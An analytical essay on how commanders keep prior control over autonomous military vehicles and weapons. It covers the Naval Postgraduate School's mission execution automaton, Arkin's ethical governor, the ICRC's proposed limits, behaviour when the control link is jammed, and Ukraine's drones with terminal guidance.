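The school's standard example is a mission in which an unmanned submarine searches two areas, takes an environmental sample and meets a second vehicle. The mission has five goals, and the orders specify what comes after each one.

| Goal | Next if it succeeds | Next if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
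| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

A goal describes a result and leaves the method to the vehicle. The order for goal 1 might specify a rectangle 500 metres by 3,000 metres and an 80% chance of detecting whatever is there. The tactical level, the middle of the three control levels, then works out the course.

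Constraints limit how the vehicle may pursue a goal. In the example, it must stay either at least 1,000 metres to the side of any shipping lane or at least 20 metres deep, and it must keep 1,000 metres away from any surface vessel it detects. Some constraints apply only to certain goals, while others apply from launch to recovery. One that applies throughout requires the vehicle to be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres, so a failing sonar can end a goal even when no ship is near.

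At first the researchers treated a broken constraint as an ordinary failure. This kept the orders simple, but a broken constraint and a failed search often call for different responses. If the vehicle has searched Area A and found nothing, it can go on to search Area B. If it has to leave Area A because of heavy shipping, the commander may prefer to skip Area B and send it straight to the meeting point. The researchers therefore added a third possible ending for each goal, besides success and failure, which the vehicle reports when it is about to break a constraint. Whoever writes the orders has to name a next step for all three endings.

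*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) uses the failure ending only for a final failure from which the vehicle can't recover. If an engine doesn't start at the first attempt, the vehicle is still working on the same goal and can try again.

The third ending has been harder to limit to one meaning. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, also use it when time has run out or the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded. This is convenient for the programmer, since all three cases need special handling. But an investigator who later reads "constraint" in the log can't tell from that word whether the submarine nearly hit a trawler or just ran out of time.

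### The automaton in symbols

The researchers call their design a *mission execution automaton*. An automaton in this sense is a mathematical description of a device that is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. They define it as

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

where

- Q is the set of states, with one state for each goal and one for each way the mission can end
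- Γᵢ is the set of calls that the automaton can make to the tactical level, such as "search Area A"
- Γᵣ is the set of responses, here success, failure and constraint
- b is a blank call, which asks for nothing, so that no response comes back and the automaton halts where it is
- δ is the transition function, (Q \ F) × Γᵣ → Q, which takes the current state and the response and gives the next state
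- γ is the call function, Q → Γᵢ, which gives the call that belongs to each state
- q₀ is the state in which the mission starts
- F is the set of final states, here "complete" and "aborted".

To include constraints, the researchers add a set C of constraints and a function τ that gives the ones in force in each state.

In the example, the automaton starts in q₁, the state for goal 1. It makes the call γ(q₁), "search Area A", and waits for a response, however long that takes. If the response is "success", it moves to δ(q₁, success) = q₂ and calls for a sample. It continues in this way until it reaches a final state. The top level only looks up each next step in a table that a person has approved, and does no reasoning during the mission.

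McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2012) call this kind of control "totally authoritarian" in *Recursive Goal Refinement and Iterative Task Abstraction for Top-Level Control*. The tactical level can only carry out commands and give answers from fixed lists, so it can't suggest a better plan as an officer might. They think these restrictions may be what produces disciplined behaviour in a robot.

The automaton generalises the Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the automaton, an outside agent replaces the tape. The agent can be a robot or a person at a keyboard, and the automaton responds identically to both, so people can play the part of the vehicle and test the orders before the vehicle runs them. One version of the program that executes the orders takes only 14 lines of Prolog code, and the orders for the example take another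 28.

### Rehearsing every path

In a rehearsal, the program prints "Search Area A!" and prompts the tester to enter whether the search succeeded. After each answer, the program issues the next command, until the mission ends. The tester repeats the rehearsal with different answers until every combination has been tried.

If each goal can end only in success or failure, the five-goal mission has 18 complete paths. They are easiest to count by working backwards. Let Pₙ be the number of ways the mission can continue from the start of goal n.

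- P₅ = 2, because the vehicle either gets home or doesn't
- P₄ = 2 × P₅ = 4, because both endings of goal 4 lead to goal 5
- P₃ = 2 × P₄ = 8, because both endings of goal 3 lead to goal 4
- P₂ = P₃ + P₅ = 8 + 2 = 10, because success leads to goal 3 and failure to goal 5
- P₁ = P₂ + P₃ = 10 + 8 = 18, because success leads to goal 2 and failure to goal 3.

Five independent yes-or-no outcomes would give 32 combinations, but a vehicle that fails at goal 1 or 2 skips some of the later goals.

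Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012), in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, had only six paths to test, because their program did not check the outcome of goals 3 and 4, which makes no difference to what follows. Going through the six made them doubt the orders. They asked why the vehicle should go home if it can't get a sample in Area A, instead of trying in Area B, and why it should carry on after getting a sample if that is the purpose of the mission. The program followed the orders exactly, so only whoever wrote them could say whether they were a mistake. A rehearsal can thus reveal a bad decision while there is still time to change it, which is probably its greatest benefit.

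A path with constraint endings works the same way. In the three-outcome version, a constraint ending in Area A sends the vehicle to the meeting point, one at the meeting point sends it home, and one on the way home aborts the mission. Suppose a fishing boat approaches during the first search and the vehicle can't keep 1,000 metres away without leaving the area. The tactical level reports "constraint", and δ(q₁, constraint) = q₄ sends the vehicle to the meeting point. It meets its partner there, and δ(q₄, success) = q₅ sends it home. On the way, its position becomes too uncertain, which breaks the constraint on navigational accuracy, and δ(q₅, constraint) = aborted. The researchers' simulator has logged this sequence of endings. The table of goals doesn't describe what an aborted vehicle physically does next. A submarine may be able to float until someone collects it, but a drone above a market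 has to land or crash.

The third ending also makes the orders take much longer to test. Suppose the vehicle goes home after a constraint ending during sampling, and goes on to the meeting point after one in Area B. The same backward count then gives 69 paths instead of 18. McGhee and colleagues found that people can test a mission exhaustively only if it has no more than about five or six phases. A computer can list far more paths than a person can. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, describes a 2020 Python program that automatically runs through a mission's variations and detects loops. But the program can't determine what the commander wanted, so a person still has to decide whether each path is acceptable.

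Reviewers can miss an error even when a program has few paths to check. In 2012 the researchers added a question before each of the mission's five goals, asking whether the vehicle could pursue it ethically. The program then had eight yes-or-no questions, which could in principle give 256 combinations of answers, but only 19 sequences could occur. The three authors examined all 19 and agreed that the program applied their ethical rules correctly. One rule was that if the vehicle couldn't ethically search Area A, it should go to goal 4, the meeting. But in a test log that Brutzman and colleagues printed beside the same rule a year later, the tester answers "no" for Area A and the program orders a search of Area B, which is goal 3. The total of 19 also fits the program in the log better than it fits the written rule, so the authors seem to have missed the error even though they checked every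 sequence. The test was a simulation, and the later version of the program does go to the meeting point.

### Loops and time limits

Exhaustive testing works only if the mission has no loops. If a failed search of Area B led back to Area A, the vehicle might alternate between the two for ever, and there would be no limit to the number of paths to test. The original design therefore forbids loops at the top level. It also forbids goals that the vehicle can never reach and non-final states that it can never leave.

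The levels below need loops. To search for an object in an area full of obstacles without a map, the vehicle can use depth-first search. The vehicle divides the area into cells, moves into a free cell and checks whether the object is there. If not, it moves to a neighbouring cell that it hasn't visited. When it finds no such neighbour, it goes back one cell and marks the cell it left as blocked. It repeats these steps until it finds the object or has tried every cell it can reach.

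Nobody can test this routine on every possible seabed. The number of steps and the memory needed for the blocked cells both depend on the terrain. With unlimited memory the routine amounts to a Turing machine, and no general method can prove such programs correct. Depth-first search always finishes in a finite area, but a programmer may still have coded it incorrectly. Testers can check that each branch of the routine works as intended, though not every combination of branches.

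The researchers solve this by setting a time limit on the search. If the search exceeds it, the tactical level stops the search and reports a failure, and δ(q₁, failure) = q₃ sends the vehicle to Area B. The top level does not need to identify whether the search was slow or badly programmed, or the vehicle was stuck behind a rock, because the commander has already decided what happens if the search doesn't succeed. People can therefore approve a mission without understanding every routine in it. The researchers would even accept experimental AI at the tactical level under these conditions.

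However, a time limit catches only errors that make a task run too long. If the search software mistakes a boulder for the object, it may report success within minutes. The automaton then moves on to sampling as ordered, with no error in any of the approved paths.

The ban on loops proved too strict for missions at sea, where crews often repeat a task until something changes. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report written for the arms manufacturer Raytheon, describes unmanned vessels that defend a merchant ship against pirates and may have to approach, warn and wait several times. The report concludes that such a mission needs loops, with points at which a person decides whether to continue and a condition that ends each loop, such as a maximum number of rounds, a deadline, low fuel or a human order. By 2022 the researchers allowed any loop with a time-out.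 A loop limited to ten rounds has a finite number of paths, but a reviewer may have to consider each round separately, because permission to warn a boat once is different from permission to warn it ten times and then shoot.

### What went to sea

The school has tested parts of this design in the ocean, starting in the mid-1990s with its first vehicle, Phoenix. Phoenix's top level worked out each mission by logical inference from rules and facts, because the researchers assumed they needed AI to replace a submarine's captain. Phoenix completed its missions, but nobody could prove in advance that it would, because a hidden contradiction among the rules might have led it to do almost anything.

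For its successor, Aries, which followed in the early 2000s, the researchers replaced inference with a fixed plan that could branch when a task failed. They ran such missions in Monterey Bay. According to Brutzman and colleagues, they could go through all possible outcomes to show that the missions were programmed as intended. These missions were good evidence that a simple table of goals can run a real vehicle.

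Neither vehicle carried ethical constraints, and the idea of a third outcome came later. By 2020 the researchers had demonstrated three-outcome logic in an eight-phase simulation in which people and robots recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. A person typed the responses during the simulation. Brutzman's report on one test of the automaton, a two-outcome mission with areas to avoid, describes a simulated calm sea with no wind, current or navigation errors. A real submarine could drift 300 metres from its estimated position and enter a shipping lane while its software calculates that it is safely outside.

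The 2020 report nevertheless concludes that commanders can now keep ethical control of unmanned systems over long distances, even against an enemy who jams and deceives them. Its evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The simulations show that the logic runs as written, but they can't show how often a vehicle in rough water would detect that it was about to break a constraint. The project's website still lists certification through field experiments among its next steps.

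### Checking the orders against the vehicle

Logically sound orders can still be impossible for a particular vehicle to carry out. A submarine with no sampling equipment can't achieve goal 2, and one that can't detect surface vessels can't obey an order to avoid them. The researchers check for such mismatches with an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and relationships that a program can reason about. Their ontology includes missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. A vehicle "can execute" a goal if it has the necessary equipment and software, and it "can identify" a constraint if it can recognise that a breach is coming. A mission is valid for a vehicle only if the vehicle can execute every goal and identify every constraint.

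The ontology also contains rules about the orders themselves. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and each ending of a goal may lead to at most one next goal. Other checks detect goals that can follow themselves. A program can run these checks in advance, even on orders too long for a person to check reliably by eye.

These checks can be less strict than they sound because the researchers wrote the ontology in OWL. OWL was designed for describing information on the web, where a missing fact may be recorded somewhere else. If nobody has stated whether a submarine can detect fishing nets, OWL treats the answer as unknown rather than "no". OWL also allows one thing to have two names, so if someone gives a mission two starting goals by mistake, the reasoning program may treat them as the same goal instead of reporting an error. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that both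 features complicate their work, and they were exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid them.

Even a stricter language would only check the information people enter. An engineer declares that the vehicle can identify a constraint, and the program treats this as true. The ontology can prove that the orders contain no instruction to break a limit, provided the vehicle's reports are true. Brutzman and colleagues go further and say it can prove that a mission has no possible execution in which the robot violates its constraints. But the ontology leaves out the physical conditions for a breach, which programmers have to describe elsewhere in text and diagrams.

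### Other ways to decide in advance

Mission orders of this kind are one form of prior control, and lawyers and philosophers have proposed others that rely less on software. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would deliberate beforehand and authorise the actions a system may take in a specified future situation. This could help when events move too fast for people to follow or too slowly for them to stay alert. Devitt calls what the commander keeps "meaningful human command", a term that shifts attention from the moment of attack to the act of authorising it.

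The medical comparison explains well why a decision can still be someone's own after they can no longer intervene, but it is weaker on two other points. Patients consent to risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. And a doctor reads the patient's directive at the bedside, where she can see whether the situation is the one the patient had in mind. Nobody can do this for a weapon out of contact, so the commander's directive would have to be as explicit as the school's orders or leave the interpretation to the machine.

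*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) makes a similar argument. It distinguishes systems that extend the will of the people who deploy them from systems to which people offload their will, and argues that the first kind remains under meaningful human control even when nobody supervises it. The five-goal mission seems to be of the first kind, since people chose every step and every alternative. But like the drone whose market filled up after the jamming began, the submarine may be following orders its commander would no longer give.

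In the other approaches, the commander writes down less. In one version of the Dutch boat interface from TNO described earlier, the operator sets the goals and the software works out the tasks. This is much quicker than specifying what should follow each of three endings for every goal, and the software can adapt to unexpected obstacles. But nobody has seen the alternatives beforehand. An operator who approves the goal "protect the harbour" may not have thought about whether that includes chasing a boat into a neighbouring country's waters.

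Software can also translate ordinary spoken or typed commands into *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. It has an operator F, for "at some point, now or later", and an operator G, for "at every moment from now on". A commander might say, "Search Area A, then meet the second vehicle, and always keep 1,000 metres from surface ships." The translation could be

F(search finished ∧ F(vehicles meet)) ∧ G(distance to ships ≥ 1,000 m)

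where ∧ means "and". A planning program then looks for a course of action that makes the formula true. If the meeting point lies 500 metres from an anchored ship that is on the map, the program can report before departure that no such course exists. The school's automaton would discover the conflict only when the vehicle got there, unless someone had noticed it in rehearsal or simulation.

This kind of translation already works for simple tasks. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang, Idrees and colleagues (2023) used large language models to translate commands into formulas, and a physical robot followed 52 different navigation commands in two indoor settings. Going to the right rooms in the right order is very different from a mission that might harm someone, but both require translating a sentence into a formula.

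A commander can lose control at that step without noticing. The formula above also allows the vehicles to meet before the search, as long as they meet again afterwards, and it doesn't specify what should happen if the second vehicle never arrives. These gaps may be harmless, but someone who can't read the notation won't find them. The software could describe the formula in plain words, or show a few sample missions and ask whether they look right. Each question makes a misunderstanding less likely but takes more of the commander's time. A commander preparing for tomorrow can answer ten questions, but the operator with twelve seconds per drone can hardly answer one, so the number of exchanges matters as much as the speed of the planner.

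The school's format could also be combined with temporal logic. Software could draft a table of goals from a spoken order, a planner could check the table for conflicts, and the commander could rehearse the result. This would save most of the writing but keep the step that made the researchers question their own orders.

### Breaches that the machine misses

All these methods depend on what the machine can perceive. The automaton guarantees that the vehicle will take the next step that a person approved, but only if the tactical level reports a coming breach. Brutzman and colleagues say that their work assumes the robot can recognise when it is about to break an ethical constraint.

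That assumption is safer for some constraints than for others. A submarine can use a pressure gauge to check whether it is 20 metres deep. Staying 1,000 metres from a shipping lane requires a chart and an accurate position, and staying 1,000 metres from a fishing boat requires detecting the boat first. Recognising civilians in a crowd is harder still. Suppose a vehicle recognises 95% of coming breaches and meets 20 of them during a deployment. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even exhaustive testing of the mission orders would not change this probability.

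The constraints on the vehicle's own condition help to some extent. Because the example requires a working sonar and an accurate position, the vehicle has to change its plans when it detects that its information is poor. But a working sonar can still miss a wooden boat among waves, and the vehicle would then detect no problem.

Commanders can reduce the problem by choosing constraints that are easy to measure. Brutzman and colleagues insist that someone or something must be able to answer every ethical question in the orders with yes or no. A drone with an altimeter and a reliable position can check "Stay above 150 metres inside this boundary", but to check "Stay above 150 metres over crowds" it must also recognise a crowd. The first rule is cruder, since it keeps the drone high over an empty village at night and doesn't protect a market held in a field outside the boundary. But a commander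 can use a map to work out beforehand how it might fail.

The school chose a relatively easy setting for its work. As Brutzman and colleagues point out, there are few civilians under water, charts show most fixed structures, and trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. In their example of a dilemma, an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine reserve. The pursuing vehicle can compare its position with the boundary on its chart, then either abort or refer the decision to a commander. It would be harder to distinguish the men beside the truck from the shoppers around them, because there is no charted boundary between them.

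An enemy can also make the machine's readings wrong on purpose. In one of the 2020 report's scenarios, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals. In the first version, a swarm of armed robots responds directly to the signals and attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the second, the robots must compare the signals with other evidence about the ship's identity and get a person's permission before using lethal force, so they report the threat and don't attack. The need for permission still applies if the robots misidentify the ship, because they can easily tell whether they have received an authenticated permission. Brutzman and colleagues present this as a success for well-written orders, which it is in a sense, but a person makes the moral judgement in real time, and the scenario doesn't test whether that person would be fooled too.

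Orders can also fail when the machine perceives everything correctly. Suppose the submarine is searching Area A and its sensors pick up a life raft. No constraint covers life rafts, and the raft is neither the search target nor in the way. The submarine follows its orders by keeping the required distance, finishing the search and moving on to its next goal. A human captain would have stopped or at least called for help.

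The 2017 version of the third ending doesn't cover this case. It lets a vehicle report "constraint" when it can't tell whether it has succeeded, but here the vehicle can tell, and nothing in its orders makes the raft a reason for doubt. After thinking of the case, the commander could add a rule about life rafts, and then others about distress flares, swimmers and drifting boats. Experience would improve the list, as it improves the standing orders of human crews. But each new rule adds endings and paths to the orders, which makes it harder for anyone to be sure what they have approved. People could test such orders by hand only up to five or six phases.

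## Limits on what the machine does between human decisions

A commander can't write a rule for every situation a machine might meet, such as coming across a life raft, but can still restrict where it goes, how long it runs and what it may act on. A submarine that searches an empty bay for an hour will meet fewer surprises than one that searches a busy strait for a week, even with identical orders. These limits apply between a person's decision and its effect, when the decision may be going out of date.

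### Limits on use

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to write such limits into law for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that these weapons strike when their sensors match something to a *target profile*, a general description such as the shape, speed or heat of a type of military vehicle. At launch, the commander knows the profile but not which object will match it, or exactly where and when. To obey the laws of war, the commander therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active, which nobody can do for a weapon that roams a province for a day.

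The ICRC would ban two groups of weapons outright: those whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes these limits:

- the weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars
- it may operate only in a limited area and for a limited time
- it may make only a limited number of attacks
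- it may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- a person must, as far as feasible, be able to supervise it, step in and switch it off in time, and where this isn't feasible, it must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The limit on targets favours objects whose legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. A tank is normally a military target whatever it is doing, but a hotel is one only while troops are staying there, and a lorry only while it is carrying soldiers. A weapon whose target profile matches that lorry may hit a similar one full of fleeing families. People's status changes fastest, because a soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected within seconds. States also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk.

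The ICRC gives no figures for area or time, but a simple model shows why they belong together. Suppose civilian lorries that match the profile turn up at random, at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one appears in an area of A square kilometres within T hours is

1 − e^(−rAT)

If r is 0.2, a weapon that covers one square kilometre for 15 minutes has about a 5% chance of encountering such a lorry, while one that covers ten square kilometres for two hours has a 98% chance. Real traffic is less regular, so a commander who measured the rate on a quiet Sunday could badly underestimate it for market day.

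A limit on the number of attacks contains the damage when a profile turns out to be wrong. The treaty on cluster munitions provides a precedent. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one meets further conditions, such as being designed to attack a single object and being able to destroy itself.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with a person supervising. Making this practice law would restrict them little today, but it would restrict them more later because they are starting to use such weapons in more places and against more kinds of target. An army fighting in a city would find it very hard to accept a rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians, since it would ban them in most of the places where the army needs help.

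Van Diggelen and colleagues take a more flexible approach, adapting the term "operational design domain", which makers of self-driving cars use for the roads and weather a car can handle. A *moral operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system, given its design, behaves in a way that people consider morally acceptable. For an armed ground robot, it might include open battlefields but not towns. For a very destructive and unpredictable system, the domain may be empty, which amounts to a ban. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a general ban could itself be immoral if it leaves soldiers in a line of fire that a robot could have entered instead.

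This idea also covers the unarmed drone over the market, which the ICRC's proposal doesn't. The drone's domain might be flight above 150 metres over inhabited places, with a working altimeter. But the definition doesn't specify whose opinion of "acceptable" counts, so the manufacturer, the army and the people in the market could each draw a different domain for the same drone. Someone or something also has to notice when the drone leaves its domain, as with a constraint in its mission orders.

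### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a further check at the moment of firing. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an *ethical governor*, a program that sits between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. The ethical governor can let a proposed attack through, change how the robot carries it out, or block it, but it can't propose an attack itself.

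The governor receives the proposed action, mission data such as the boundaries of the zone where the robot may attack, and a sensor report. The report gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. They also supply the rules, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Rules from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement for the mission go into a separate, temporary memory.

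The program then works through these steps:

1. It checks that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that someone has assumed responsibility.
2. It compares λ with τ. If the certainty is too low, the robot may not attack, though it could move to get a better view.
3. It evaluates every prohibition as a logical statement, such as "the target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark". If any of them is true, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
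4. It looks for at least one obligation that applies, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, it blocks the attack, even though no rule forbids it.
5. It compares the expected civilian harm with the military necessity.

For the last step, people rate the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. At each point it checks the prohibitions again, then estimates casualties and damage to buildings using circles around the point of impact. It selects the release point with the least estimated harm. If that harm is within the limit, the attack goes ahead. Otherwise the governor tries the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

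This procedure minimises harm for one weapon at a time, not across all of them. In Arkin's made-up figures, a 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and can harm civilians within 20 feet. If the bomb has an acceptable release point, the program never tests the missile. The simulated drone carried four missiles, which together would have a 59% chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴) if their results were independent. A commander might reasonably prefer either option, but the order in which the program tests the weapons determines which one it selects.

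Arkin's team demonstrated the governor only in simulation. They set the drone's other software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building, then found one that spared both and allowed the attack, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

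The demonstrations show that the rules work as written when the inputs are correct, but not that a drone could tell mourners from fighters at a funeral, because the simulation supplied the identities. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate recognition was a major assumption, and the Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders depend on much the same assumption.

### Can a program weigh the people in the taxi?

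The usual objection to the governor is that no program can compute whether an attack is proportionate, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. The ICRC holds that even deciding whether a person is a lawful target can't be reduced to numbers, and its account of proportionality suggests that calculating it is harder still.

Military advantage depends on the wider situation, so destroying one of two identical convoys may bring a much greater advantage than destroying the other. A convoy carrying fuel to a besieged garrison loses most of its importance if the garrison surrenders that morning. Several states, including Britain and Germany, also say that the advantage must be assessed for an attack as a whole and not only for isolated parts of it. The ICRC adds that the attack must then have defined limits, and that separate strikes count together only if they are related. A programmer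 would have to turn these considerations into a rule. Civilian harm also includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts off its electricity, but the governor's circles don't include them.

Arkin replies that the governor examines more options than a typical soldier would, and he expects machines to become able to recognise targets accurately despite the confusion of battle. He has also argued that robots could behave better than soldiers under stress. The point about options is a good one, because a computer can test hundreds of release points before a pilot has finished considering a second. But however many options the computer tests, whether the deaths in the taxi are acceptable depends on the table, which people have to fill in.

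The objection is therefore right about the weighing, but the demonstration didn't really have a program do it, because people had done it in advance in a five-row table. This is a crude form of prior control. "Low" collateral damage may cover both an empty taxi and one with a family inside, and a commander who assigned level 2 earlier in the day may not have considered either case.

The governor is easier to defend as a second check on an attack that a person has already approved. If it wrongly blocks the attack, the army loses a target. If it wrongly lets the attack through, the civilians are no worse off than without it, as long as the person didn't check less carefully because the governor was there.

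### When the link fails

The governor reports blocked attacks to an operator, but the report won't get through if an enemy is jamming the radio. Designers have to decide beforehand what a machine does when it loses contact, and they have four main options.

The machine can abort, in which case the drone over the market would fly home or land. This is probably best for the people below if the drone can still navigate. An attack drone carrying explosives may have nowhere safe to land, so it would have to disarm or destroy itself. The ICRC asks for such a mechanism on any autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise. Some of the rules on sea mines that states agreed in 1907 set a precedent by requiring mines to become harmless when the user lost control.

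The machine can also hold, circling or waiting until the link returns. This keeps the decision with the operator if the interruption is short. A ship can wait for days, but a small drone may have only minutes of battery left, and an enemy who notices it circling can shoot it down.

Alternatively, the machine can continue with the last decision a person made. Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts them off, as 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported in August.

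Finally, the designer can let the machine make decisions that belonged to the operator while the link worked. For example, if the chosen vehicle has gone, the machine may look for another. General John Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, came close to suggesting something similar for defence against drone swarms. Defense One (2021) quoted him as saying that a person might have to make the first decision, but that he wasn't sure "any human can keep up with a drone swarm".

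The choice also affects what an enemy gains from jamming. If drones abort when jammed, a jammer defeats them all. If their authority widens, jamming removes human judgement while the weapon keeps working. An army that faces constant jamming will want its drones to continue, which seems a reasonable compromise, but how much freedom this gives the machine depends on the order. After "hit this vehicle", the machine has little left to decide. After "hit any military vehicle in this valley", it has nearly the same freedom as under widened authority, though the code for continuing may be the same in both cases.

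The law makes it harder to rely on an early decision. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and the ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own. The law may also require attackers to use a weapon that allows a person to intervene, if one is available. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly holds that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control during use. This makes more sense as a rule for machines that still have to choose a target, because taken literally it would also rule out artillery shells, which nobody can call back. A designer could apply it by having the drone abort or hold if it loses the link before a person has selected a target, and continue only if it loses the link afterwards.

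### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has the most experience with drones that continue in this way. Its most common attack drones are small aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the video just before impact. With *terminal guidance*, a person selects the target and the drone steers itself to it during the last part of the flight.

CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a simple module, sometimes consisting of a camera and a chip, that engineers attach to a drone to help the pilot recognise objects and lock on to one. The software then tracks that object in the picture and steers towards it without needing a radio link. The machine controls only the approach, so this is low-level autonomy, and the ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply.

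CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports success rates of around 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance. It also reports that destroying a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a target takes 1/p drones on average, which is 5 to 10 at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones.

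The size of the gain is less certain. CSIS summarises it as three to four times the success rate, but its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. The paper draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting good results, and pilots may not use guided and unguided drones against the same targets. Success also means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not hitting a particular point on it. Still, a large improvement is plausible, because the guidance removes two common causes of failure, jamming and unskilled pilots.

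Adoption began slowly. Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones. In early 2025, Breaking Defense reported Bondar's estimate that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought that year to have guidance.

*Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026) describes a larger trial, whose results Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. After the lock, the pilot let go of the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

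Two hits in three attempts is a low standard. A drone with a true hit rate of p passes with probability p²(3 − 2p), so a drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but the number of hits would rise with the number of drones even if accuracy stayed the same.

None of these figures measures how often the drones hit the wrong thing. At a 75% success rate, a quarter of the drones come down somewhere else or fail in another way, and a hit on a wrongly identified truck may still be counted as a success. The ministry stresses that a person decides on the use of the weapon, but how much that person knows when deciding depends partly on the distance to the target. According to CSIS, the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two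 kilometres in the best conditions. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiastic user of one such system who says that you may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a box around it. A pilot who locks on to that box is approving a target suggested by software, an arrangement Sharkey puts at level 3 and considers unacceptable.

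### From carrying out a decision to making one

The more a machine searches for its own target, the less precisely a person can name that target at launch, as three examples from van Diggelen and colleagues' spectrum illustrate. The crew that fires a torpedo can point to the ship. People who lay a smart mine that responds to a certain engine sound can name the type of ship, but not which ship will pass or when. A commander who sends out a target-seeking vessel to neutralise threats can't name even the type, because whether a boat is a threat depends on what its crew intends. For example, a boat racing towards a harbour could be carrying a bomb or a woman in labour.

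The ICRC treats the mine, but not the torpedo, as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. That is sensible for law, because the user of a mine does not know the particular target. For moral judgement, the step from the mine to the vessel is probably bigger, because the mine compares a sound with a recording, while the vessel has to interpret a word that people might disagree about even if they had all the facts. Van Diggelen and colleagues also offer a general rule that a machine may show no autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read strictly, this would exclude the torpedo too, since its steering affects whether it hits. The rule works better if it covers only behaviour that changes what the weapon hits.

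A drone with terminal guidance is like the torpedo. Several newer drones are closer to the mine, and some may have gone further. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) retells a *New Scientist* report about an experiment near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. The drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that drones entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, and then searched for targets and attacked them. Afterwards there were destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers in the area. Kokhanovskyi is describing his own field, however, and wreckage in a battle zone doesn't show which weapon caused it. The technology hasn't come into wide use.

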